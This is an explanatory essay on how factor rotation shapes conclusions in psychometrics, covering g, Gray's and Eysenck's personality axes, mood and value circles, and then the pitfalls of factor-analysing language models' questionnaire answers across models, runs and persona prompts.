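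Carroll (1995), a psychologist who had spent much of his career on the factor analysis of mental tests, replied in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* that factor analysts don't regard factors as physical things, and that the idea that a factor is a cause is only a hypothesis, to be tested with other evidence. He also thought Gould had misunderstood Thurstone. Thurstone acknowledged almost from the start that the mental abilities he identified might correlate. He published them as uncorrelated in 1938 because his methods were unfinished, and because Thorndike had warned him against putting too many innovations in one paper. By 1941, after a study of eighth graders, he accepted a general factor behind the correlations among the abilities.

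The rule-following example shows what happens to g when we rotate the axes. Suppose its four behaviours are instead two verbal and two spatial tests. The oblimin solution then has a verbal and a spatial factor, with loadings of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.51 between the factors. We can treat these two factors as tests and explain their correlation by a general factor, g, on which each loads √0.51, or 0.71. Each original test then loads 0.81 × 0.71 = 0.57 on g, which gives the fourth description of that example. John Schmid and John Leiman published this procedure in 1957.

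The g factor seems to vanish in the varimax solution, but every solution has to account for the positive correlations between tests. Here, the correlation of 0.33 between verbal and spatial tests comes from each test's small loading on the other factor (2 × 0.78 × 0.21).

In this example, g accounts for about half of the variance that the factors explain, which matches Carroll's estimate for a typical cognitive test. Gould, however, had written that g rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests.

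So Gould was right that a good fit cannot show that g is a single thing, but wrong to suggest that rotation eliminates it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that positive correlations can arise without a single cause, if each test draws on a different sample of many small, independent causes. Carroll himself noted that psychometricians still disagreed about whether g is one trait or a composite of several, and that a g computed from mostly verbal tests may be weighted towards verbal ability. The two camps came to agree that narrower abilities sit below a general factor, but not on what causes that factor.

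### Eysenck's axes and Gray's

Hans Eysenck described personality using extraversion and neuroticism, a tendency towards strong negative emotion. In 1970 his former student Jeffrey Gray proposed that the underlying causes lay along two other lines in the same plane. One was anxiety, which Gray tied to sensitivity to signals of punishment, and the other was impulsivity, which he tied to sensitivity to signals of reward. In this scheme extraverts are people who respond more to reward than to punishment, and neurotic people respond strongly to both. If the turn is 45 degrees, then

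impulsivity = (neuroticism + extraversion) / √2

anxiety = (neuroticism − extraversion) / √2

Zinbarg and Revelle (1989), in *Personality and Conditioning*, accepted that psychometrics could not distinguish the two theories. But the theories differ on how people learn. Eysenck thought that introverts are more easily aroused and so learn faster from any kind of reinforcement, unless arousal is already high.

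| | Eysenck's prediction | Gray's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from cues for punishment | Introverts do better | Introverts do better |
| Learning from cues for reward | Introverts do better | Extraverts do better |

Gray's main evidence came from animals. *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality* (Pickering and Corr, 2008) recounts that anti-anxiety drugs changed how animals responded to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward, but had little effect on their responses to reward itself. Newer drugs that worked by a different chemical route had the same effects on behaviour. These selective effects are a better reason to prefer an axis than anything in a table of correlations.

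Zinbarg and Revelle tested the theories in four experiments with a total of 310 students. The students saw letters on a screen and had to learn which ones to respond to by pressing a mouse button, gaining or losing points depending on what they did. Anxiety and impulsivity predicted learning more consistently than extraversion and neuroticism did. In the two largest experiments, high anxiety tended to help students low in impulsivity and hinder those high in it. This interaction remained when the analysis also included extraversion and neuroticism, which showed no matching interaction.

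Unlike a linear effect, an interaction can favour one pair of axes over another. If learning rises linearly with impulsivity, it also rises linearly with the sum of extraversion and neuroticism, so both theories can describe the result. But the product of impulsivity and anxiety equals (neuroticism² − extraversion²)/2, so a researcher who tested only for linear effects of extraversion and neuroticism, and for their product, would miss an interaction between impulsivity and anxiety.

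The experiments didn't prove Gray right, though. He had expected anxiety to affect learning to hold back, but it also affected learning to press. If his 45-degree turn were correct, anxiety should also correlate at 0.71 with neuroticism and at −0.71 with extraversion. The actual correlations were between 0.73 and 0.88 with neuroticism, and between −0.16 and −0.51 with extraversion. Zinbarg and Revelle concluded that the 45-degree turn was incorrect, and that impulsivity lay outside the plane of neuroticism and Eysenck's later extraversion scale, which mostly measured sociability. If so, the experiments partly compared different questionnaires, not just different axes in one plane. The impulsivity scale had only nine items, with reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.68.

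Other accounts of Gray's theory use a smaller angle. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes his anxiety dimension as about two parts neuroticism to one part introversion, which puts it about 27 degrees from neuroticism. Pickering and Corr give a rotation of about 30 degrees.

The impulsivity axis had the weaker basis. Gray had drawn a line across the ancient circle of temperaments from "anxious" to "carefree" and then taken the line at right angles to it, which ran roughly from "thoughtful" to "impulsive". Pickering and Corr remark that he could as easily have picked "careful" and "optimistic", and say he repeatedly admitted that the label was ad hoc. Doubts about the axis led to *Gray's impulsivity dimension* (2006), which tested whether reward sensitivity and rash impulsiveness are separate traits. In 2008 Pickering and Corr thought the evidence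 now favoured extraversion as the trait linked to reward, an idea they had once resisted. That would put the axis back where Eysenck had it, but they wanted more data before settling the matter.

They also describe a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on which brain systems are involved. Luke Smillie and colleagues simulated three such systems that had independent sensitivities but influenced one another's activity. The reward system's average output depended on all three sensitivities. If people answer questionnaires by thinking about how they usually behave, their answers will reflect a mix of the three sensitivities, and the questionnaire's axes need not line up with any one of them.

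### Pleasantness and arousal, or positive and negative affect

In 1980 James Russell arranged moods around a circle with two axes, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes rotated about 45 degrees from his. They called one positive affect, from sluggish to excited, and the other negative affect, from calm to distressed.

The names of the axes caused more confusion than the choice of rotation. Happiness and sadness are at opposite ends of the pleasantness axis, while positive and negative affect are at right angles to each other and so roughly uncorrelated. In an ideal circle, happiness correlates at 0.71 with positive affect and −0.71 with negative affect. But because of the names, readers can easily mistake the lack of correlation between positive and negative affect for a discovery that happiness and unhappiness are independent. Watson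 and Tellegen later renamed their axes positive and negative activation, but the confusion has persisted. LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, call it pervasive.

The two sides nearly agreed on the structure itself. Yik, Russell and Barrett (1999), in *Structure of self-reported current affect*, compared four systems for describing mood, including these two, and found "huge but not perfect overlap". But *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999) reviewed the evidence and found that moods do not fit a circle closely. The dimensions are not entirely independent, and only pleasantness has fully opposite ends. This finding is about the shape of the data, so it would hold whichever axes we drew.

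Some psychologists looked to personality for a reason to prefer one pair of mood axes. Meyer and Shack (1989), in *Structural Convergence of Mood and Personality*, analysed mood and personality together and found that positive affect shares a dimension with extraversion, and negative affect with neuroticism. This supports Watson and Tellegen's mood axes only if extraversion and neuroticism are the right axes for personality, which Gray had disputed.

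Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Circumplexes*, used a method that doesn't depend on either pair. They gave 395 students questionnaires about mood and about social behaviour, each of which forms a circle, and found that the circles overlap along a single line. On the mood circle, this line lies 35 degrees from pleasantness and 10 degrees from the ideal position of positive affect. On the interpersonal circle, it lies close to extraversion. The relationship is weak, since no social scale correlated above 0.29 with any mood scale. The result gives some support to positive affect as a useful direction for studying sociability, though a study of illness or sleep might support a different direction.

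### The Big Five and HEXACO

The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness. They come largely from lexical studies, in which researchers collect common personality words from a dictionary, ask people to rate themselves or others on these words, and factor-analyse the ratings. The method is based on the idea that people will have coined words for the differences between them that matter most.

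Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee's HEXACO model differs from the Big Five in two ways. It adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility, which runs from sincere and modest to greedy and sly, and it redefines agreeableness and neuroticism. A quick temper, which counts mainly towards neuroticism in the Big Five, is a sign of low agreeableness in HEXACO. Sentimentality moves from agreeableness to a factor called emotionality, which also includes fearfulness and anxiety.

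In a simplified picture with Big Five agreeableness on the horizontal axis and neuroticism on the vertical one, sentimentality lies at 45 degrees and temper at 135 degrees. Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts one through sentimentality and the other through temper, which gives something like HEXACO's emotionality and (reversed) agreeableness. The real change is less tidy, partly because HEXACO's honesty-humility also includes some of what belongs to agreeableness in the Big Five.

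Adding a factor enlarges the factor space, so lexical data can provide evidence for or against the added factor. Ashton, Lee and their colleagues reported in 2004 that similar sets of six factors had appeared in studies of seven languages. In *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (2009), Saucier also found a strong case for an alternative to the Big Five.

Behavioural evidence also gives good reason to keep honesty-humility apart from agreeableness. In *It Takes Two* (2013), Benjamin Hilbig and colleagues had people play games with money. Honesty-humility predicted how fairly they shared when the other player had no say, and agreeableness predicted whether they accepted an unfair offer from someone else. The results are much weaker evidence on whether a quick temper belongs with disagreeableness or with anxiety, and the correlations among the words can't settle that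 question.

### Simple structure and good-versus-bad evaluation

Lexical researchers at least choose their items by a rule. If simple structure is a fact about personality, it should appear in words chosen this way, not only in questionnaires from which researchers have removed the items that load on two factors.

Erik Pettersson and Eric Turkheimer tested how much simple structure personality data contain in *Item selection, evaluation, and simple structure in personality data* (2010). They analysed a set of relatively unselected personality words and a carefully constructed questionnaire, and compared each with data simulated to have strong or weak simple structure. The unselected words had little simple structure, and the questionnaire had a moderate amount. In both, much of the simple structure came from a strong dimension of positive versus negative evaluation.

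The words "thrifty" and "stingy" show how evaluation could do this. They describe similar conduct, but one is praise and the other is criticism. Suppose words for people are plotted on a plane, with careful versus free spending on one axis and good versus bad on the other. If most of the words are clearly flattering or clearly unflattering, the points cluster towards the two ends of the good-bad axis and leave gaps at the sides. Varimax will then tend to put an axis through the clusters. That axis is well determined, but by the way people praise and criticise each other.

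Rotation can also separate evaluation into its own dimension. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, analysed 57 pairs of opposite traits and found versions of the Big Five in all seven data sets. They then transformed the three largest factors into one dimension of general evaluation and two of description. A reader who saw only the original factors would think that people differ on three traits, while one who saw only the transformed factors might think that raters first decide whether they like someone and then fill in the details. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex*, went further and separated evaluation from description. They cite a review of evidence that "good or bad" may be the first stable disposition children notice in people.

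The Big Five seem to reflect more than evaluation, because rewording items to sound more neutral makes answers less affected by social desirability while largely preserving the five factors. Evaluation looks like a bigger problem for the higher levels of the hierarchy. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* found that the evaluative factor in several inventories was most strongly related to the items that people find desirable. This raised the question of whether evaluative wording is the reason so many inventories seem to have a general factor of personality.

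### Giving up privileged axes for a circle

Willem Hofstee, Boele de Raad and Lewis Goldberg (1992) attributed their colleagues' repeated question, "whose Big Five?", to the lack of simple structure. They argued that most trait words blend two or more factors, so the factors' positions are unstable and it is hard to find labels that everyone accepts. They proposed ten circles instead, one for each pair of the five factors, with each word placed by its two largest loadings. The five axes are still needed to draw the circles, but words that fall between axes now have a place too.

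The interpersonal circle goes back further, to Timothy Leary's work in the 1950s. Jerry Wiggins, who developed the best-known questionnaire for it, used dominance and love as the axes. Extraversion and agreeableness lie in the same plane, rotated from those axes by an average of 23.5 degrees in estimates that Yik and Russell report. In their own data, the first two principal components had variances of 3.21 and 3.00, out of a total of 8. Because these variances are nearly equal, the direction of the first component means very little.

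A circular model can still be tested and proved wrong. The correlation between two scales must depend on how far apart they are around the circle. The correlations of an outside variable with the scales should also rise and fall once around the circle, as a cosine wave. A researcher can then report the height of the wave and the angle of its peak. If the peak is 0.30 at an angle of 35 degrees on the mood circle, the variable correlates at 0.25 with pleasantness, 0.17 with arousal and 0.30 with positive affect. These three correlations describe the same result, so nobody has to decide which mood dimension is "really" responsible.

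But researchers can build a circle into a questionnaire, just as they can build in simple structure. Wiggins refined his adjectives over several rounds until they formed a circle. Other researchers then tested how closely the adjectives fit one. A 1997 study found that they fell short of an ideal circle, but a 2000 study that used a method designed for circles found an excellent fit.

A circular model has become the main theory in the study of values. Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values, which run around the circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Schwartz placed values that agree in practice close together and values that conflict far apart. Power and achievement,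 for example, both involve a concern with status, while someone who seeks power over others will often have to act against benevolence.

Schwartz tested the order mainly with multidimensional scaling, which places values that correlate strongly close together on a map. Only the distances between values matter, so rotating the map doesn't change the result. If achievement regularly appeared between benevolence and universalism, the theory would be wrong.

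Schwartz treats values as a continuum that researchers can divide more or less finely to suit their purpose. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values instead of ten, and presented this as a refinement of the theory. He also summarises the circle with two axes, openness to change versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. These axes are convenient, but rotating them by 20 degrees would not undermine the theory, whereas finding the values in a different order would.

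No dispute was settled by showing that one pair of axes fitted the correlations better. Gray's drug studies and Zinbarg and Revelle's experiments shifted opinion about particular axes, although the reward axis later moved back towards Eysenck's. Researchers studying mood, social behaviour and values found that they could do much of their work without choosing axes, as long as they reported where on the circle a result fell.

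## Who are the respondents when a language model is tested?

The psychologists who disagreed about axes mostly agreed that they were describing differences between people, but researchers who test language models have not agreed on what counts as a respondent. A row of their data can be a model, a single run of a model, or a model playing a character. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) lists this choice among the field's open problems.

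Factors describe how respondents differ, so the choice of respondents determines the factor space before anyone rotates it. Suppose all the chatbots in the eight-behaviour example were equally warm. Only assertiveness would vary, so the factor space would shrink from a plane to a line, and no rotation could recover a warmth factor, even if every chatbot were very warm.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What a factor describes |
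|---|---|---|
| Many models in their default state | Training data, size and fine-tuning | Differences between the models in the sample |
| One model, run many times | Random choices during text generation | Fluctuation around that model's usual answers |
| Models with persona prompts | The prompts, and how each model responds to them | Differences between the characters that models portray |

### Many models in their default state

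People usually have this population in mind when they say that one chatbot is more agreeable than another. Two recent surveys also study it. One covers 50 models, and the other, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), covers 56.

Default models can differ because their developers used different data and fine-tuned them differently. But most developers train their models to be helpful, polite assistants, which may leave little difference for a personality test to measure. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

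Those 244 models are also not independent. Models in the same family share training data, and many public models are modified copies of a few pre-trained ones. If each family has m models and a share r of the variance lies between families, an average over n models is about as precise as an average over n/(1 + (m − 1)r) unrelated models. With five models per family and r = 0.5, 244 models give about the same precision as 81 unrelated ones.

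A single family of models can also shape a factor. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about chatbot behaviour and found five factors, including deference and verbosity. Contreras then repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factors, but the verbosity factor changed a lot without OpenAI's four models. Its congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two columns of loadings are and equals 1 when they are proportional, fell to 0.61.

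Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by splitting each language's value into a part shared by its family and a part specific to that language. In one of its analyses, two grammatical features correlated across families, but it was unclear whether they also correlated within families.

The same approach could work for language models if researchers knew which models belonged to which families. Where developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, the PhyloLM method can estimate it from the model's outputs. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

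### One model, run many times

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. If a researcher gives one model the same questionnaire 100 times, these random picks produce all the variance in the answers.

Repeated runs of a single model can be independent of one another, unlike related models. But an item that gets the same answer every time has no variance and cannot load on any factor, however much that answer reflects the model's training. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) could not run a factor analysis on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested without personas, because most items showed no variance at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

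One of their solutions was to set the answer to the first question themselves and leave it in the conversation while the model answered the other 59. This creates variance, but the resulting correlations may only show how a model stays consistent with an answer it did not generate.

Runs on a single day also provide little evidence about whether a model's answers are stable over months. *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), a review by Zierahn's group, reports mixed evidence on this.

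### Models with persona prompts

Researchers can also get variance by giving a model different personas. Sühr and colleagues (2023) used 100, including a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. Other researchers give each persona or other prompt to several models, and one study of values treats 693 model-prompt pairs as its respondents.

Much of the variance now comes from whoever wrote the prompts. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's Big Five scores and asked them to fill in a questionnaire as that person. Of the models, GPT-4 gave the answers that most clearly matched the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So if a researcher writes prompts that vary along the Big Five, finding five factors in the answers may only show that the model followed the prompts. When the models instead received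 the person's social media posts, their answers did not consistently improve.

Prompts that never mention traits avoid this circularity but can create correlations of their own. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with human respondents on questionnaires about work. A persona tended to push a model's answers in one direction across items that people treat as separate. The median model's answers to an item varied about half as much as people's.

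Persona rows are not independent either. If ten models each play the same 50 characters, the data have 500 rows but only 50 characters and ten models.

### Why a factor between models need not exist within one

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, it is mathematically possible for two test scores to be positively correlated across language models but negatively correlated across runs of the same model.

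Suppose that half the variance in each of two items lies between models and half between runs of the same model. If the items correlate at 0.8 between models and −0.4 within them, the correlation across all the rows is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2

which describes neither the models nor the runs. Averaging 30 runs of each model before computing the correlation raises it to 0.76, close to the between-model value.

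Contreras's main analysis used 15 runs of each model and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once. The correlations still included variation between runs, so Contreras repeated the analysis on the 25 models' averages and found nearly the same factors, with congruence of at least 0.99. This is good evidence that the factors describe differences between models, but it does not show whether a given model's more deferential answers also tend to be wordier.

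Some factors that explain differences between models cannot explain differences between runs of one model. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed ability test scores and found that the usual factor model produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size, which is the same in every run of one model.

The distinction also matters for training. Suppose models that follow formatting instructions also tend to keep to stated limits, and a researcher names the shared factor "rule-following". The two habits may occur together because some developers include examples of both in their training data. Teaching one model to follow formatting instructions might then do nothing to make it keep to stated limits.

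### Measurement invariance and 100 runs of GPT-4

Comparing models with people requires the questionnaire to work in the same way for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If X is a respondent's set of answers, ξ is the respondent's position on the trait and g is the group the respondent belongs to, a questionnaire is invariant when

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. The item "I leave my belongings around" would fail this test, because a careless person would often agree with it, while an equally careless chatbot has no belongings.

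Researchers usually test invariance in steps. Metric invariance requires equal loadings in both groups. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which are the expected answers of a respondent at the zero point of the trait. A claim that GPT-4 is more agreeable than the average person needs both. A stricter form also requires equal residual variances.

The 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues illustrates the problem with the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They gave it to GPT-4 100 times at a temperature of 1, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. Eighteen items got the same answer every time, so they dropped these, extracted five principal components from the rest and applied varimax. They then compared the loadings of one openness item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, with published loadings from 470 people:

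| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 people | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 100 runs of GPT-4 | 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The paper treats loadings below 0.3 as low and concludes that the item cannot measure personality in GPT-4. But the gap between 0.25 and 0.60 depends partly on the axes. Varimax rotation set these axes separately for each data set, and "openness" in the GPT-4 data is the label for the component on which the openness items had the largest total loadings. If an axis ran through the item, its loading would be √0.18, or about 0.42, above the 0.3 threshold.

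The last column gives the item's communality, which is the share of its variance that the five components together explain. Orthogonal rotation does not change this share. It is 42% in people and 18% in GPT-4's runs, so rotation alone does not explain the difference.

Even 18% is not evidence of a shared trait, because five components will explain some of the variance in pure noise, and more of it when there are few respondents. If 100 respondents answered 42 items at random, standard results on random correlation matrices imply that five components would explain roughly a quarter of the average item's variance. With 470 respondents and 60 items, the figure would be about a seventh. The human result is far above chance, unlike the GPT-4 result.

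This test is narrow because it reports only one item and one model from 2023. It also compares differences between people to random fluctuation in a single model. A closer human counterpart would be one person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times, and that person's answers might not show five factors either. The test does show that researchers can't treat repeated runs of GPT-4 as a sample of people.

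### Evidence for valid scores under persona prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different population of respondents. They tested 18 models, each with 1,250 prompts, one for each combination of 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale. They counted each prompt as one respondent. Under each prompt, the model completed two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 scales for related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

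For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Scores for different traits correlated at about 0.4, ignoring sign. Models without instruction tuning did badly, but the larger tuned models mostly gave reliable scores that related to the other scales much as human scores do.

In another experiment, researchers prompted the largest models to display each trait at a specified strength. Questionnaire scores then correlated at 0.67 on average with ratings of social media posts that the models wrote from the same character descriptions, compared with 0.38 for people. However, a prompt for a very anxious character influences both the questionnaire and the posts, whereas people receive no such instruction.

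These results concern variation across prompts within one model. If GPT-4o plays a character who seems extraverted on one questionnaire, the character will probably seem extraverted on the other too. This helps people who want to simulate survey respondents or adjust a chatbot's manner, but it does not show that GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama 2 by default, or that models differ from one another along five traits. Summaries can obscure this distinction. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, says that advanced instruction-tuned models have "a psychometrically valid synthetic personality" and that researchers verified this by varying the prompts.

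Agreement between two questionnaires does not determine the axes either. Suppose that two tests of warmth and assertiveness agree at 0.9 on each trait and that different traits are uncorrelated. If we rescore both tests for engagement and bluntness, the same will be true of those traits. Both questionnaires in the study already used the Big Five axes, so their agreement could not show whether other axes would have worked as well.

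Serapio-García and colleagues considered conventional factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because repeating 50 biographies under different wordings does not produce enough random variation between individuals. They ran one anyway as an exploratory check, and chose the equamax rotation because it gave the most interpretable results. Over 72% of items loaded on the expected factors for the two best models, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Since they picked the rotation for its interpretability, the 72% is weak evidence that the Big Five axes are the right ones.

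Other persona studies did not find the five factors. Sühr and colleagues (2023) tested three language models on the BFI-2, and none reproduced the human pattern. A plain five-factor model fitted GPT-4's answers poorly, with a CFI of at most 0.58, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the CFI was only 0.71 for people, who had answered a different Big Five questionnaire. A factor model that divided each trait into three narrower ones showed a clearer difference, with a CFI of 0.90 for people and at most 0.55 for GPT-4. Since no language model's data fitted acceptably, a formal test of equal loadings was pointless. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, also failed to recover the expected factors from persona-prompted OpenAI models.

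The two sets of findings are partly compatible. GPT-4's answers in the 2023 paper also had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.90. Alpha is high whenever enough items correlate with one another, whether or not they form the expected factors. Trait totals can therefore be consistent, and agree across questionnaires, even when the items do not form five groups. The choice of models and the length of the questionnaire may explain some of the remaining difference.

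*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) accepts that persona prompts can steer scores but considers this weak evidence of personality. It replaces written personas with numerical inputs fitted to human factor scores, and checks whether the simulated population has the same factor structure as humans. This could produce better survey respondents. But we cannot use a model trained to reproduce human factors to learn which factors describe models without such training.

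### How well a factor can place one model

Even after a researcher has chosen a population and fixed the axes, a single model's position on a factor is partly undetermined. Each respondent has a score on every factor and a leftover part for every item, so there are more unknowns than items.

The best linear prediction of a factor from the items explains a share ρ² of the factor's variance. If f is the factor score and p is the prediction, then f = p + u, where u has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with every item. Now reverse the sign of u to get another set of scores, f′ = p − u. It has the same variance as f and the same correlation with every item, so it fits the factor model equally well. The correlation between the two sets is

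ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

In 1955, Louis Guttman published the minimum correlation between two equally valid sets of scores for the same factor. The minimum is 0.2 when ρ² is 0.6 and zero when ρ² is 0.5.

With one factor, ρ² = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the items. The BFI-2 has 12 items for each trait. If all 12 load at 0.60, as the openness item does in people, ρ² is 0.87 and the lowest possible correlation is 0.74. If they load at 0.25, as that item does in GPT-4's runs, ρ² is 0.44 and the lowest possible correlation is −0.11. Two researchers could then give the same runs slightly negatively correlated scores, and both sets of scores would be consistent with the data.

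The same indeterminacy affects rankings. Suppose two models have predicted scores of 0.5 and 0, and ρ² is 0.6. The undetermined part of each score has a standard deviation of √0.4, or 0.63. If these parts are independent and normally distributed, there is about a 29% chance that the model with the lower predicted score is actually higher on the factor. Running both models more often removes the random variation in their answers, but not the variation specific to each item. Adding items that load on the factor does help.

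Many researchers avoid the problem by averaging the answers to a fixed list of items, as Contreras did and as Serapio-García and colleagues did. The answers fully determine the average, and anyone can use it to rank models on those items. The uncertainty returns only when someone treats the average as the model's position on an underlying trait.

Factor scores are also relative to the sample. A score of 1 would mean one standard deviation above the average of Contreras's 25 models, and adding ten terse models would raise the verbosity scores of the original 25. With 100 runs of a single model, the average score on every factor is zero by construction. Such an analysis can show which of GPT-4's answers vary together, but not how open or agreeable GPT-4 is.

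## Do personality questionnaires measure several traits in models or one way of answering?

If researchers give the same questionnaires to many models in their default state, they can compare the models with one another, but they still have to work out what the models differ in. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, reported that the factors in models' answers were largely arbitrary and very unlike those in human answers. Two larger surveys followed in 2026. One research group concluded that models differ mainly in how far they claim an inner life, and the other that they differ mainly in which end of the answer scale they favour.

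### One large component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinocchio Dimension*, gave 1,411 items from 45 questionnaires to 50 models from 16 providers. The questionnaires cover personality, anxiety, mindfulness, values, sexism and much else. Each model received one item at a time, with no instruction to play a character, and replied with a number.

In the main analysis, Plisiecki and colleagues first analysed each questionnaire separately, using factor analysis with oblimin rotation if there were more models than items and principal components otherwise. They kept only each model's score on the first factor, which left a table of 50 rows and 45 columns. They then standardised the columns and computed the table's principal components. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next two explained 12.0% and 6.8%.

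This procedure gives a five-item scale of life satisfaction the same weight as a 100-item personality inventory. The BFI-2 measures five traits in people but contributes only one column, so the procedure also discards most of any difference between models on those traits before the main analysis starts. When a questionnaire has several factors, the score that the procedure keeps depends on the rotation.

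Each of the 45 scores has an arbitrary sign, but the percentages don't depend on these signs. Multiplying one score by −1 reverses the signs of its correlations with the other scores and of its loading on the component, but doesn't change the component's variance or any model's score on the component. The signs do matter for comparing loadings across questionnaires. Plisiecki and colleagues tried to predict items' loadings from their wording and got an adjusted R² of only 0.037, which they blamed partly on arbitrary signs.

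They named the first component the Pinocchio Axis, after the puppet who wants to be a real boy, because they think it reflects how far a model presents itself as having experiences. A small model from Cohere scored highest and GPT-5.4 Pro lowest. The 50 models spanned about 19 units, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were nearly 12 units apart, which suggests that fine-tuning matters more than who built the model.

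Part of the case for this reading comes from a second prompt, under which the models answered as a typical person would. They disagreed much less under this prompt. On "My life has a clear sense of purpose", for example, the variance between models was about 12 times as large when they answered as themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues argue that models agree on what people are like but differ in what they claim about themselves. A score that gives more weight to items with a higher ratio between these two variances correlates at 0.86 with the first component, though both are computed from the same answers. Some of the highest ratios are also for items about curiosity and persistence, neither of which requires an inner life.

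Human ratings provide a more independent check. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six qualities, including how much each item concerns inner experience and how favourably agreeing with it would portray someone (social desirability). Plisiecki and colleagues then used the ratings to predict the strength and direction of each item's association with the first component. The six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance in these associations across 289 items. Only inner experience (standardised weight +0.23) and social desirability (−0.41) made clear contributions of their own.

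Models at the high end of the component tend to agree with both statements about inner experience and unflattering statements, but agreement with unflattering statements is the stronger predictor of a model's position. Someone who saw only these weights might have named the component "admits to faults". Good-versus-bad evaluation, which complicates human personality data, appears here too.

### How rotation changes the name

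The first component explains 47.1% of the variance in the 45 summary scores, but much less of the variance in the answers themselves. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,308 of the items together in a follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. The first component explained 19.2% of the variance and the second 8.4%.

The first component explains a larger percentage of the variance in summary scores than in single items, because whatever is peculiar to each item averages out. Suppose every item correlates at 0.2 with every other item. The first component of the items explains about 20% of the variance. If we add the items in groups of ten, the group totals correlate at 10 × 0.2/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71, and the first component of 45 such totals explains 72%, although the models' answers are the same.

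A large first component also does not imply a single cause. In the example of rule-following and candour, the first component explains 58% of the variance, but two correlated traits describe the data equally well.

In the follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues kept two components, because a third did not reliably reappear when they split the models into halves, and then applied varimax. Items about distress, poor self-control and questionable ambitions such as gaining power load on one axis, which they call A. Items about warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning load on the other, B. The weighted score from the first paper correlates at 0.79 with A and 0.64 with B, so it lies between the two, roughly 40 degrees from A.

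The original axis measures how much inner experience models claim. After rotation, one axis (A) measures how readily they admit to distress and faults, and a second, nearly independent axis (B) measures how warm and meaningful an inner life they describe. On a new questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both score 0.09 on A, but they score 0.86 and 0.48 on B. A single axis of claimed experience would obscure that both models largely deny distress and faults but differ in how much warmth and meaning they describe.

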